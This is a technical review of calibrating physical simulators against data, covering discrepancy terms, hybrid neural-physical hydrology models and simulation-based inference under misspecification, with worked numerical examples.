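The data can't determine β, so every remedy adds an assumption about the discrepancy. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan knew from engineering that a machine does no work without effort, that friction is negligible at very small efforts, and that losses grow as effort increases. They turned this into four conditions on the Gaussian process: δ and its slope are both zero at x = 0, and the slope is negative at 0.5 and at 1.5. With 31 measurements, the estimate of β rose from 0.535 to 0.641.

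The condition on the slope at zero is particularly powerful because it requires the real curve and the simulator to start with the same slope, which is how the example defines β. Modellers rarely have such precise knowledge about a simulator. O'Hagan adds that extrapolation also requires knowing how the discrepancy behaves outside the measured range, which he calls "seriously challenging".

Plumlee's remedy of 2017 needs no engineering knowledge. According to *Representing Model Discrepancy in Bound-to-Bound Data Collaboration* (2019), he argued that, under certain assumptions, the discrepancy should be orthogonal to the gradient of the simulator. In plain terms, the discrepancy may not contain any pattern that a small change in the parameters could have produced. A small change in β alters the simple machine's output in proportion to x, so the condition is

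∫ x·δ(x) dx = 0

Replacing δ(x) with the real work minus βx and solving for β gives

β = ∫ x·(real work) dx / ∫ x² dx

For efforts between 0.1 and 4, the condition gives β = 0.565, exactly the value that the straight-line fit approaches with unlimited data. This β is unique, but it is the one that brings the simulator closest to reality on average. That makes it the right value for a tuning parameter, but here it isn't the machine's efficiency.

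The same thing happens in Li and Xiong's example of a falling ball, which they take from Plumlee. The simulator ignores air resistance, and its closest fit over the first second of the fall has a gravitational acceleration of 7.41 m/s² instead of the example's true value of 10 m/s².

Li and Xiong instead split the difference between reality and the simulator into two parts:

D(x, θ) = δ(x) + b(x)·(θ − θ*)

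D is the difference when someone runs the simulator with parameter θ, and θ* is the true value. The second part comes from using the wrong parameter and disappears at θ*, where only the missing physics δ(x) remains. To separate the parts, the user has to state in advance the total of δ(x) over some range, which is its integral c. For the simple machine between 0.2 and 4, the calculation comes down to

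β = (4.58 − c) / 7.98

where 4.58 is the area under the real curve and 7.98 is the area under the line y = x. The measurements supply only the 4.58. If c is zero, the default, β is 0.574. If c is −0.6035, the correct value, β is 0.650. Li and Xiong acknowledge that different values of c amount to different definitions of the parameter.

Rough knowledge can still help a lot. An engineer who knows only that friction is small at low effort can set the total discrepancy to zero for efforts between 0.2 and 1 and leave the rest free. For the falling ball, setting the total discrepancy to zero over the first half second, before air resistance has built up, gives an estimate of 8.94, compared with 7.76 when it is set to zero over the whole second.

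The table shows the results for the simple machine between 0.2 and 4. The closest-fit value is a theoretical limit, and the others are average estimates from 31 measurements.

| Assumption about the discrepancy | β |
|---|---|
| Smooth and centred on zero | 0.535 |
| As small as possible overall (closest fit) | 0.566 |
| Total of zero from 0.2 to 4 | 0.574 |
| Total of zero from 0.2 to 1 | 0.629 |
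| Zero at first, then increasingly negative | 0.641 |
| Exact total known | 0.650 |

The spread comes almost entirely from the assumptions, because the measurement noise in these tests was only 0.01. With noise of about 0.25, as in the first table, the seven measurements below an effort of 1 would determine β only to within about ±0.15. Relying on the range where the simulator is nearly right reduces the bias but leaves fewer and weaker measurements.

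### The 2026 extrapolation method

The 2022 method assumes that the difference D changes in a straight line as θ moves away from its true value, but the output of many simulators curves. Xiong and another colleague named Li therefore added a third part. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, write

D(x, θ) = δ(x) + b(x)·(θ − θ*) + (θ − θ*)²·ω(x, θ)

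where ω is an unknown function described by a Gaussian process. The user still has to state the total of δ(x), and ω must average zero over the same range. The method subtracts the simulator's output at many trial values of θ from each real measurement and estimates all three parts from the resulting table. It also gives a range of uncertainty for θ*, which the 2022 version did not directly provide.

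In the first test, the true parameter was 2.5. With 11 measurements, the typical error was 0.49 for Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, 0.79 for the closest fit, 0.062 for the 2022 method and 0.010 for the new method. The new method also had the smallest errors in every other simulated comparison.

The measurements can't explain errors this small. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the average of 11 measurements is uncertain by 0.03. If the total discrepancy is known to be zero, this makes the parameter uncertain by 0.06, which is the accuracy the 2022 method achieves. The new method is six times more accurate. Its error also did not shrink with more data. With 61 measurements it was 0.011, while the 2022 method's error fell to 0.028.

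The extra accuracy cannot come from the real measurements, but two features of the tests could explain it. In all five simulated examples, the true value lies exactly in the middle of the range the method searches. In four of them, the simulator's formula also contains a term centred on the true value, such as (θ − 5/2)² when the true value is 2.5.

Another test suggests the same thing. Li and Xiong varied the assumed total discrepancy c and found that the new method's estimate stayed close to the true value of 2, which they present as a strength. But c is supposed to determine the parameter, so changing it should move the estimate. The actual total in this example is −0.37, and by the model's own equations, assuming zero instead implies a parameter of 1.82. Yet the method's typical error around 2 was only 0.013. Examples with the true value away from the centre would show whether the method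 can find the parameter when the set-up doesn't favour it.

The paper also includes an industrial test on mirrors for the machines that print computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Heating makes a mirror's layers mix, which reduces the mirror's reflectivity. The simulator describes this mixing with two unknown parameters but omits effects such as growing roughness and sudden structural changes. Li and Xiong had 100 measurements at temperature settings from 250 to 500. They calibrated on the measurements up to 400 and predicted those at higher settings.

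| Method | Typical error in reflectance | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| Orthogonal discrepancy | 0.023 | 60% |
| Bayesian version of the closest fit | 0.113 | 0% |
| New method without the third part | 0.028 | 100% |
| New method | 0.011 | 100% |

The orthogonal discrepancy and the closest fit both gave narrow ranges for the two parameters, but their prediction intervals for hot mirrors often or always missed the measurements. So a narrow range is not evidence that a parameter is right. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method left the parameters very uncertain, but its intervals contained nearly all the measurements.

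This is a harder and more relevant test than the simulated ones because the researchers held back the hottest conditions. But it uses one split of one data set, which the company altered for confidentiality, and it has no baseline that uses only real measurements. The true parameters are also unknown. In the simple machine, a wrong β predicts better at high effort than the true one, which weakens Li and Xiong's argument that the good predictions are indirect evidence that the parameters are physically meaningful.

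### One surrogate trained on both sources

Calibration needs many simulator runs, so modellers often replace a slow simulator with a surrogate, a fast statistical approximation trained on its output. The surrogate normally reproduces the simulator's errors, and modellers use real measurements only afterwards, to set the parameters. In *Bayesian surrogate training on multiple data sources*, Reiser, Bürkner and Guthke (2026) also use real measurements to train the surrogate.

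Each simulator run comes with known parameter values, but real measurements don't. So the method first fits the surrogate's coefficients to both sources while estimating the real system's parameters. It then discards that parameter estimate and makes a new one from the real data alone. The first step weights the two sources by α, as in co-training, but sums each loss over records instead of averaging it. At α = 0.5, every record therefore counts equally, whichever source it comes from.

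For comparison, they trained two separate surrogates, one mainly on simulations and one only on real data, and combined their forecasts with weights α and 1 − α.

In an artificial test, the simulator reproduced a rising trend but left out a slow wave on top of it. The researchers had 100 simulator runs covering inputs from 1 to 200 and 30 noisy measurements between 1 and 100. Training on real data alone gave the best predictions for new points between 1 and 100, but training on simulations alone was best between 100 and 200, because the real data contained no information about the trend there.

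When the test points came equally from both ranges, the jointly trained surrogate had its lowest error at an α between 0.2 and 0.6. With five times as many points from the measured range, the best α was about 0.1, so the best weight again depended on the conditions of use.

Reiser and colleagues also compared their approach with Kennedy and O'Hagan's on an equal mix of points. Kennedy and O'Hagan's explicit discrepancy term gave the best probability forecasts. Joint training had a lower error in the average prediction for α between 0.2 and 0.5, by at most about 7 percent, but a user would have to choose α without seeing the test data.

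Joint training doesn't solve the problem of estimating physical parameters. In the same artificial example, the estimate of the simulator's parameter was most concentrated at α = 0.5, but the true value received the highest probability at α = 1, when the surrogate learned from simulations alone. This is probably because the surrogate learns part of the missing wave from real data, so its parameter no longer has quite the same meaning as in the simulator.

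The researchers then tried to forecast the first wave of COVID-19 in Italy. The simulator was a standard epidemic model that moves people from susceptible to infected to recovered, with a constant contact rate. They trained on 60 days of case counts, up to April 23, 2020, and predicted the next 14 days. The surrogate trained on real data alone predicted that infections would rise again. The one trained on simulations predicted too steep a fall. Joint training did best at an α of about 0.45.

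Mixing the two separate forecasts worked less well. At equal weights, the middle half of the mixed forecast stretched from one prediction to the other, but the mixture gave little probability to the values in between, where the actual counts lay. The disagreement between the two forecasts is still useful to a modeller because it suggests that the simulator is missing something. The researchers point to its constant contact rate, which a neural network could adjust from day to day.

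## Neural networks that adjust a physical model

A neural network can make up for physics that a simulator lacks. In the COVID-19 forecast, for example, the network could supply a new contact rate each day, or it could leave the epidemic model unchanged and correct the predicted case counts. Either way, the hybrid model usually predicts much better than the simulator alone. But a network flexible enough to replace missing physics can also cancel physics that the modeller meant to impose, and the prediction score may not show this.

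### Adding a correction to the output

The simplest design, which researchers call delta learning, keeps the simulator and adds a network c trained on the differences between its output and the real records:

prediction = η(x, θ) + c(x)

This works well when the difference is simpler than the quantity. Suppose the engineer in the falling-ball example looks up g instead of fitting it. With g = 9.81, the simulator underestimates the fall time by 0.06 seconds from 10 metres and 0.17 seconds from 20 metres. A straight line through the six differences gives a correction of 1.04 seconds at 100 metres, for a predicted time of 5.6 seconds. The true time is 6.4 seconds, but this is closer than the 4.8 seconds from the simulator with a fitted g. A correction that levels off beyond the last measurement would give only 4.7 seconds.

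If the parameters θ are also unknown, the data can't separate them from the correction, as with the simple machine. Yin and colleagues' 2021 method APHYNITY therefore looks for the smallest correction that still lets the model fit the data. Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation*, describe it for systems that change over time:

rate of change of y = F(y, θ) + c(y)

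where F is the known physics.

Choosing the smallest correction works for a pendulum whose simulator leaves out friction. Friction depends on the pendulum's speed, while the pull of gravity depends on its angle, and over full swings the two are nearly uncorrelated. Changing the gravity term therefore can't make the friction correction smaller, so the estimate of the pendulum's natural frequency is about right. In the simple machine, however, friction grows with the effort that drives the machine, so a lower efficiency β makes the correction smaller. The method would return the closest-fit value of 0.565 instead of the true 0.65.

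Hydrologists have also tried passing the simulator's output to a network that makes the final prediction. *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Jiang and colleagues used this method in 2020 to raise the median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency in 591 US river catchments from 0.48 to 0.71. But a network with no simulator reached 0.72 on a slightly larger set of catchments. Feng and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Frame and colleagues, in which a network that corrected a hydrological simulator did no better than the same kind of network on its own.

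### A new parameter value every day

The other design puts the network inside the physical model, where it sets the parameters at every time step:

θ(t) = g(weather up to day t, properties of the catchment)

The physical model uses these values to compute the day's river flow. Training adjusts the network g by comparing the computed flow with the measured flow, so nobody has to measure the parameters directly.

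The simplest river model has one store of water, and its outflow each day is k times the amount stored. Suppose the store holds 50 mm of water, expressed as a depth over the whole catchment, and there is no rain or evaporation for three days. The river gauge records daily outflows of 2, 5 and 1 mm.

| Day | Water in store | Measured outflow | k needed | Outflow if k stays at 0.040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
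| 1 | 50 mm | 2 mm | 0.040 | 2.00 mm |
| 2 | 48 mm | 5 mm | 0.104 | 1.92 mm |
| 3 | 43 mm | 1 mm | 0.023 | 1.84 mm |

With a constant k, the outflow from a store that receives no water can only fall, so the modeller would see from the measured rise to 5 mm that something was missing, such as a release from an upstream reservoir or a storm that the rain gauges did not record. If k can change each day, the model fits all three days exactly and the modeller has no sign of the omission.

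The same method can fit any record in which the flow never exceeds the water in the store, because k can always equal flow divided by storage. For new days, the flow isn't available as an input, so the network must calculate k from the weather. But a network that can predict flow from weather can also learn to produce the right k, since storage also depends on past weather. The equation therefore hardly restricts what the hybrid model can predict. The main remaining restriction is that the model can't create water, and this restriction weakens if the network also controls evaporation.

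### Wrong physics with good scores

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, tested how much the physical structure matters. They used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that can retain information over long periods. It received daily rainfall, temperature and potential evaporation, along with 22 fixed properties of each catchment. They trained on river records from Great Britain for 1980 to 1997 and tested on 669 catchments for 1998 to 2008.

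They attached the network to three physical models. The first, called SHM, is a conventional model with separate stores for soil water, fast runoff and slower underground flow. The second has a single store. The third, called NonSense, sends water through its stores in an implausible order. Rain first enters the deep groundwater store, which normally releases water slowest, then moves to a shallower underground store, then to the soil, and finally to the river.

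The table gives the median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency. The last column compares each hybrid's soil store with soil moisture from ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land conditions that was not used to train them.

| Physical model | Constant parameters | Network sets parameters daily | Hybrid's correlation with soil moisture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single store | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
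| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| None (LSTM alone) | – | 0.87 | – |

The single-store hybrid predicted slightly better than the one with the conventional structure. Even the NonSense hybrid beat the ordinary SHM in 60 percent of catchments, although the researchers had calibrated SHM separately for each catchment. None of the hybrids beat the LSTM alone, which was the real-only baseline.

The soil moisture results suggest that an internal variable's agreement with data not used in training is weak evidence that a hybrid has kept its physical meaning, though modellers often argue from it. The correlation was 0.86 for SHM and 0.85 for the NonSense hybrid. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues explain that soil moisture depends strongly on rainfall and evaporation, which drive all the models. Almost any store fills when it rains and empties in dry weather. An LSTM without a physical model reached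 a correlation of 0.90 when a small readout was trained on its internal values.

Enforcing conservation of water made some predictions worse. The SHM hybrid scored below zero in 44 catchments, compared with 3 for the LSTM alone. SHM with constant parameters also did very badly in 37 of those 44, which suggests that the rainfall or evaporation data were wrong. An LSTM can learn to compensate for rainfall readings that are always too low, but a model that conserves water can't add the missing water.

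In some catchments, the network appeared to use SHM sensibly. In one, the parameters followed the seasons, making less water available for runoff in dry periods. In another catchment, the parameters changed rapidly from day to day and raised the score from 0.73 to 0.90, which suggests that they were making up for something SHM lacked.

### Measuring how much the network intervenes

Two years later, Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, proposed a way to measure this compensation. If the physical model is right, its parameters can stay constant and the network has little to do. If it's wrong, the network has to keep changing them. The researchers measured the amount of change by its entropy, which describes how widely a set of values spreads out:

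H = −∫ p(x)·log p(x) dx

where p(x) is the probability density of the value x. For a parameter scaled to lie between 0 and 1, values spread evenly over the whole range have an entropy of 0. Values spread over a tenth of the range have an entropy of −2.3, and those spread over a hundredth have −4.6. A perfectly constant parameter has an entropy of minus infinity.

Adding up the spread of the parameters was misleading, because a model could lower its total, and so improve its result, by including a useless parameter that hardly varies. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore measured the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states, the internal numbers it updates each day. Every model in a comparison had the same number of hidden states, and an LSTM without a physical model served as the reference. Entropy below that reference suggested that the physical model made prediction easier, and entropy above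 it suggested that the physical model made prediction harder.

They first checked the measure on artificial rivers. They generated flow from real British weather with a one-store model,

Q = S^β / k

where S is the stored water, β is 1.2 and k is 24. A third parameter, set to 0.8, scaled evaporation. They then trained LSTMs attached to the true model and to several wrong ones. All of them fitted the flow almost perfectly, so their scores could not identify the true model.

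The entropy ranked the true model first. With that model, the network kept the parameters nearly constant and recovered all three values. A version with an unnecessary threshold, which the network set to zero, ranked close behind. A store whose outflow was proportional to its contents needed more intervention than the LSTM alone, and two such stores needed even more. However, these tests had no measurement noise, and the true equations were among the candidates.

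### How the network bypassed the physics

For the British catchments, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues retrained the 2024 models with slightly different procedures. The scores barely changed.

| Model | Median score | Median entropy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM alone | 0.865 | −151.2 |
| LSTM with NonSense | 0.801 | −128.2 |
| LSTM with SHM | 0.839 | −113.1 |
| LSTM with single store | 0.852 | −111.0 |

The LSTM without a physical model had the lowest entropy in 91 percent of the 671 catchments. SHM, the most realistic of the three physical models, had the lowest in only eight. By this measure, adding a physical model usually made the network's task harder.

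To see what the network was doing, the researchers examined one catchment in detail. In the NonSense hybrid, the level of the groundwater store stayed almost flat, so water passed through without accumulating. The network bypassed the soil store in a different way. The outflow from that store is

outflow = inflow · (contents / capacity)^β

If the store contains 80 mm, its capacity is 100 mm, β is 2 and 10 mm of water arrives, the formula releases 6.4 mm and keeps the rest. If the network lowers the capacity to 80 mm, all 10 mm flows straight out. In the trained hybrid, the capacity closely followed the contents, so the store held back almost nothing. The rest of the model behaved like a single store with a delay, although the code still contained three stores in the wrong order.

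Similarly, in the same catchment, the network left SHM's groundwater store unused and sent most of the water through the fast-runoff store. SHM had already predicted this river well with constant parameters, so the flow predictions did not reveal the change. The hybrid's groundwater storage variable no longer represented the groundwater in the catchment.

Letting the network change fewer parameters limits how much of the physical model it can bypass. When Álvarez Chaves and colleagues let it vary only one of SHM's eight parameters, the combined model scored only slightly higher than ordinary SHM. The entropy was higher than with all eight, which they attribute to the network having only one parameter through which to correct the whole model. The score was lower than with all eight, so a modeller would at least see that something was still missing.

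They also tested the earlier design, in which an LSTM receives the output of a finished simulation. The scores came close to those of the LSTM alone but did not exceed them. The NonSense model's output reduced the entropy in about 80 percent of catchments, more often than the realistic model's did, so a simulator can supply a convenient input even when its physics is wrong.

### What the referees objected to

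The paper's referees disagreed about how much entropy can show. Georgios Blougouras and Shijie Jiang, who reviewed it together, pointed out that physical equations can be useful even when they don't improve flow predictions, because they provide other quantities such as evaporation. They also warned that low entropy may only mean that the network has arrived at a combination of errors that cancel out.

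An anonymous second referee objected that entropy measures variability, not correctness. Noisy data or real changes in the river could also require variable parameters. The referee also argued that making every parameter variable gave the network too much freedom, since networks take the easiest route to a good prediction. Physical equations also encode causal relationships, such as higher temperatures increasing evaporation, and entropy doesn't test whether a hybrid preserves them. The referee asked for tests on rivers without gauges and for training on other variables as well as flow.

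In their first *Author's response* (2025), Álvarez Chaves and colleagues replied that they were explaining the 2024 results and that comparing each hybrid with an LSTM on the same catchment accounts for some of the difficulty of the data. They agreed that entropy does not measure causality. They noted that checking internal variables would not have resolved the question, because the NonSense hybrid had passed the soil moisture check.

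The second referee was not persuaded and declined to support publication. The second *Author's response* (2025) added the test with one variable parameter and described two catchments where the physics did seem adequate. In one, SHM scored 0.900 with constant parameters and 0.923 with the network, while the LSTM alone scored 0.921. The hybrid's entropy was also lower than the LSTM's. The editor accepted *When physics gets in the way* after two rounds of major revisions, according to the journal's review record.

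The paper's results support the second referee on the meaning of entropy. Among the three hybrids, the one with the lowest entropy had the most implausible physics and the worst score, while the one with the highest entropy predicted best. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues say that low entropy doesn't prove a structure is realistic, and that a fair comparison needs models that predict equally well, unlike these three. The examination of the individual stores, which doesn't depend on the entropy measure, is stronger evidence that the network bypassed the physics.

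### Where physical structure seems to help

Feng and colleagues gave the network much less freedom. They applied HBV, a widely used model with stores for snow, soil water and groundwater, to 671 US catchments. A single network learned how HBV's parameters depend on features such as soil and slope, and at most two parameters could change from day to day. The original HBV scored 0.628 with constant parameters learned this way. An improved version scored 0.694 with constant parameters and 0.715 when two of them could change daily. An LSTM alone scored 0.72.

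About three-quarters of the improvement over the original HBV therefore came without any daily adjustment. The daily changes also had a plausible physical explanation. HBV doesn't model vegetation, so it can't represent plants using more water in summer. When Feng and colleagues let the parameter that controls evaporation vary, the correlation with satellite-based estimates of evaporation rose from 0.787 to 0.833. Varying the runoff parameter instead left it almost unchanged, at 0.790. This is better evidence than a single high correlation, because the improvement appeared in the process that the parameter controls. But the study didn't include a deliberately wrong model for comparison.

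Feng and colleagues warned against letting too many parameters vary. They said some, such as the groundwater drainage rate, should stay constant, and that a model in which every parameter varies might become little more than an LSTM. The British studies later tested almost exactly this kind of model.

A physical structure may also improve predictions only under conditions that are rare in the training data. *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions* (Bohl, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports an advantage for hybrids over both physical models and neural networks used alone. A test on years similar to those in the training data could miss this advantage. In the journal's open discussion of the paper, Sacha Ruzzante asked how to define "generalizability", and the definition can change which model ranks higher. For example, if a hybrid's score falls from 0.80 to 0.78 in warm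 years while an LSTM's falls from 0.87 to 0.82, the hybrid loses less accuracy but the LSTM still predicts better.

Rare floods are another such case. *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, September 2026) presents a hybrid version of HBV that covers more than 800,000 stretches of river. At 2,831 gauges, its median score for hourly flow was 0.683, compared with 0.461 for the National Water Model, the simulator the US government uses for forecasting.

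The comparison with networks is a better test of the value of the physics. On a smaller set of well-studied catchments, the hybrid scored 0.710 and two LSTMs scored 0.716 and 0.726, so overall accuracy was about the same. For floods that occur less than once a century on average, one of these LSTMs had a typical peak-height error of 59 percent. The hybrid's error was about a third smaller, and its typical timing error was 3 hours, compared with 5.5 for the LSTM. At low flows, however, the hybrid had a larger bias than that LSTM.

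Some of the hybrid's advantage in floods may come from better inputs. It used a different rainfall data set from the two LSTMs, and it divided each catchment into many small areas, whereas the LSTMs treated each one as a whole. Yang and colleagues haven't tested the predictions for stretches of river without gauges.

Another of their tests avoids these problems because it compares two versions of the same hybrid. They removed the equations for rain that falls too fast to soak into the ground, along with a setting that allows faster runoff. The overall score hardly changed, from 0.710 to 0.706, but errors in flood peaks increased at every level of flood rarity. Including these processes helped most with sharp floods in small, dry catchments, where intense rain is most likely to run off the surface. The network therefore could not fully compensate for the missing processes.

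### Training on simulated cases beyond the measured range

Physical equations often hold far outside the range of the measurements, but the network that supplies their parameters may not be accurate there. Wehenkel and colleagues studied hybrid models that estimate a system's parameters from initial observations and then predict its later behaviour. An encoder estimates the parameters, and another part of the model combines the known physics with a learned correction.

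Suppose an encoder is trained on pendulums with natural frequencies between 1.5 and 3 radians per second, then given data from a slower one with a frequency of 1.0 and a period of 6.3 seconds. If the encoder never returns a value below 1.5, the hybrid will predict a period of at most 4.2 seconds. The error comes from the encoder's frequency estimate, since the pendulum equation is still valid.

Expert augmentation retrains the encoder on simulated examples from a wider range:

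1. Train the whole hybrid on the real records, then freeze the learned correction.
2. Ask experts which range of physical parameters the model might meet in use.
3. Draw new parameter values from that range, and use the physics and the frozen correction together to simulate what such systems would do.
4. Fine-tune the encoder on the real and simulated records. The true parameters of the simulated ones are known, so the encoder can learn directly from them.

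Without augmentation, the hybrid models predicted well under the training conditions but failed when the physical parameters moved outside that range. Augmentation improved predictions for three simulated systems, and Wehenkel and colleagues also report better generalisation with recordings of a real double pendulum.

The method assumes that the learned correction stays accurate over the wider range. If the correction describes friction at low speeds and friction behaves differently at high speeds, the simulated high-speed examples will be wrong. The encoder will learn those errors, and testing it on more simulated examples won't reveal them, because the same faulty correction produced the test examples.

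### How to tell whether the physics is doing any work

A simple check is to retrain the hybrid with constant parameters and compare it with the version whose parameters change daily. Going by median scores, daily parameters reduced the share of the variation in flow left unexplained (one minus the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency) by about 7 percent in Feng and colleagues' improved HBV, 36 percent in SHM and 59 percent in the NonSense model. A small reduction means the physical model makes most of the prediction, although its constant parameters may still be compensating for missing physics.

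A model with a deliberately wrong structure is a good control for any other evidence. If the NonSense model does as well on a test as the realistic one, passing that test is little evidence that the physics is right. If Acuña Espinoza and colleagues had compared only SHM with the soil moisture data, the result would have seemed to confirm its physics.

The second referee's point about causes suggests checking whether the hybrid responds in the right direction when one input changes, which needs no new measurements. Suppose a model computes evaporation as a factor α times potential evaporation. On a warmer day with plenty of water in the soil, potential evaporation rises from 3 to 4 mm, and with α fixed at 0.9, actual evaporation rises from 2.7 to 3.6 mm. But the network that sets α also receives the temperature. If it lowers α to 0.6, evaporation falls to 2.4 mm, even though warmth increases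 evaporation in the model's equation when α is fixed.

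## Estimating hidden quantities with networks trained on simulations

Hydrologists can check a flow forecast against the river gauge the next day, but other simulators help to estimate quantities that are hard to measure. For example, a doctor can record a patient's blood pressure continuously, but measuring how much blood the heart pumps can involve injecting cold fluid and tracking the temperature downstream. A simulator of the arteries computes the pressure wave from the heart's output, whereas the doctor needs to estimate the output from the pressure wave. Simulation-based inference trains a neural network to do this.

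### From simulations to a probability distribution

The method has four steps:

1. Draw many values of the hidden quantity θ from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what people believe about θ before seeing the data.
2. Run the simulator at each value, with random noise, to produce data like an instrument's.
3. Train a network to take the data and return a probability distribution q over θ.
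4. Give the trained network the real data.

Training minimises the average of

−log q(θ | simulated data)

where θ is the value that produced the data. The loss is small when the network assigns high probability to the right value. Suppose that in 60 percent of the simulations resembling a certain pressure wave, the heart pumped between 4 and 5 litres a minute. The network then does best by giving that range a probability of 60 percent. The ideal distribution is called the posterior. Scientists use the method when a simulator can generate data but nobody can write down a formula for how probable the data are.

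### Checking the network against its own simulator

Suppose a sensor takes 100 readings of a fixed quantity, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a well-trained network should return a distribution of about the same width.

Simulation-based calibration tests whether the probabilities given by the network are right. ("Calibration" here does not mean adjusting a simulator's parameters.) For each test case, the tester draws a new θ, simulates data from it, takes nine random values from the network's distribution and counts how many lie below the true θ. If the distribution is right, every count from 0 to 9 is equally likely. If it is too narrow, the true θ lies outside the range of the nine values too often, so 0 and 9 are too common. If it is too wide, the middle counts are too common. In practice testers use more draws. Ruhlmann,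 Arbel and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, take 500 for each of 1,000 test cases. They also warn that a network can pass by always returning the prior, whatever the data, so testers need to measure accuracy as well.

Networks can be overconfident even when the simulator is perfect, because training is only approximate. If the sensor network outputs a standard deviation of 0.05 when the correct value is 0.1, its 95 percent intervals contain the simulated truth only 67 percent of the time. Simulation-based calibration reveals this fault. In *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) documents this kind of overconfidence and argues that it does more harm than excessive caution, since it can lead scientists to reject a correct theory. The thesis develops two remedies, both of which reduced overconfidence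 in experiments. Balancing adds a term to the training objective that favours wider distributions. Bayesian neural networks account for uncertainty about the network's weights, which helps when simulations need so much computation that only a few can be run.

Neither remedy corrects errors in the simulator. If the simulator omits air resistance, as in the falling-ball example, better training only brings the network's estimate closer to the wrong value of g implied by the simulator.

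### An offset that no internal check can find

*Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration* (Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a simulator error that cannot be detected from the data. In a version for the sensor, the true value is 10, but the sensor reads 2 too high and the simulator assumes no offset. The 100 readings average about 12, and the network returns 12 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its estimate is 20 standard deviations from the true value.

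Simulation-based calibration doesn't detect the problem, because the simulated test data have no offset and the network handles them correctly. Comparing the real readings with simulated ones doesn't detect it either, because readings scattered around 12 with a standard deviation of 1 are exactly what the simulator produces when θ is 12. Statisticians usually call a model misspecified only if no parameter value can reproduce the data, and by that definition this simulator isn't misspecified. Wehenkel and colleagues therefore call a simulator misspecified if the posterior it implies is wrong for real observations.

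Taking more readings makes the overconfidence worse. With 10,000 readings, the stated standard deviation falls to 0.01, and the estimate is 200 standard deviations from the true value. Good prior knowledge hardly helps. Even if the prior is centred on the true value with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is still off by 1.98 after 100 readings.

*An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) notes that fits to data from different conditions may give incompatible estimates. Separate fits exposed the friction in the simple machine this way. But a constant offset shifts every estimate equally, so the estimates would all agree despite the error. A discrepancy term like Kennedy and O'Hagan's can't distinguish the offset from the quantity being estimated, because a value of 12 with no offset fits as well as a value of 10 with an offset of 2.

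The same limit applies to methods that use more simulations to correct a network's coverage. In *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation*, Jarugula, Nord and colleagues (2026) trained a network on about two million simulated images of galaxies whose gravity bends the light of other galaxies behind them. They corrected its overconfidence using 50 simulated universes with 100 images each. From 100 images, the corrected network estimated the density of matter in a standard simulated universe with a median uncertainty of 2.9 percent.

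The test images were all simulated too, on the assumption that astronomers can perfectly subtract the light of the galaxy in front. If they can't, the resulting error could be similar in every real image, in which case combining 100 images would not remove it, just as averaging 100 readings does not remove the sensor's offset. Jarugula and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method guarantees correct coverage on real data.

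### Twenty readings with known true values

Suppose the engineer also has 20 single readings from the same sensor, each of an object whose true value is known from a better instrument. Subtracting the true value from each reading leaves the offset plus noise. The average of the 20 differences estimates the offset with a standard deviation of 1/√20, or 0.22. (A few real tests can correct an estimate of a model's average performance in much the same way.) Subtracting the estimated offset from 12 gives a value near 10, with a standard deviation of

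√(0.1² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.25

The new interval is about two and a half times as wide as the old one, but it reflects the actual uncertainty. Taking more readings of the unknown object can't bring the total uncertainty below 0.22, because the uncertainty in the offset remains. Using 100 known objects instead of 20 would reduce the total uncertainty to 0.14.

The reference values matter as much as the readings. If the reference values contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the final uncertainty rises from 0.25 to 0.33. If the better instrument reads 0.5 too high, the corrected estimate will also be 0.5 too high, and again the data will not show the error.

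This correction is easy because a single number describes the simulator's error. When the data are images or pressure curves, the simulator may be wrong in many ways at once, and there is no single offset to subtract.

### Matching real observations to simulations

Wehenkel and colleagues developed RoPE (robust posterior estimation) for such cases. It needs a simulator, a small set of real observations with known true values (called pairs here), and a batch of real observations whose hidden values the user wants to know.

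RoPE first trains a network on simulations in the usual way. Part of this network, the encoder, reduces each observation to a short list of numbers. RoPE then runs the simulator at the true value from each pair and fine-tunes a copy of the encoder until the numbers it produces for the real observation nearly match those for the simulated one.

A few pairs can't teach the encoder everything, so RoPE next compares the whole batch with fresh simulations. It uses optimal transport, a method for matching two collections at the lowest total cost, where the cost of a match is the distance between the two descriptions. Each real observation i receives a set of weights α(i, j) that add up to one, and its final distribution is a weighted average of the distributions for the matching simulations:

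p(θ | real observation i) = Σ α(i, j) · q(θ | simulation j)

In a made-up example, a real observation matches three simulations with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The network's estimates of θ for these simulations are 9, 10 and 12, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The weighted average is 9.9, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Most of this uncertainty comes from not knowing which simulation corresponds to the real observation, and the original network's standard deviation of 0.1 doesn't include it.

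The parameter γ controls how widely RoPE spreads the weights across simulations. If γ is very small, each observation matches only a few simulations and the result may be overconfident. If γ is very large, every simulation gets the same weight and the result is the prior. Wehenkel and colleagues used 0.5 throughout and recommend values between 0.1 and 1.

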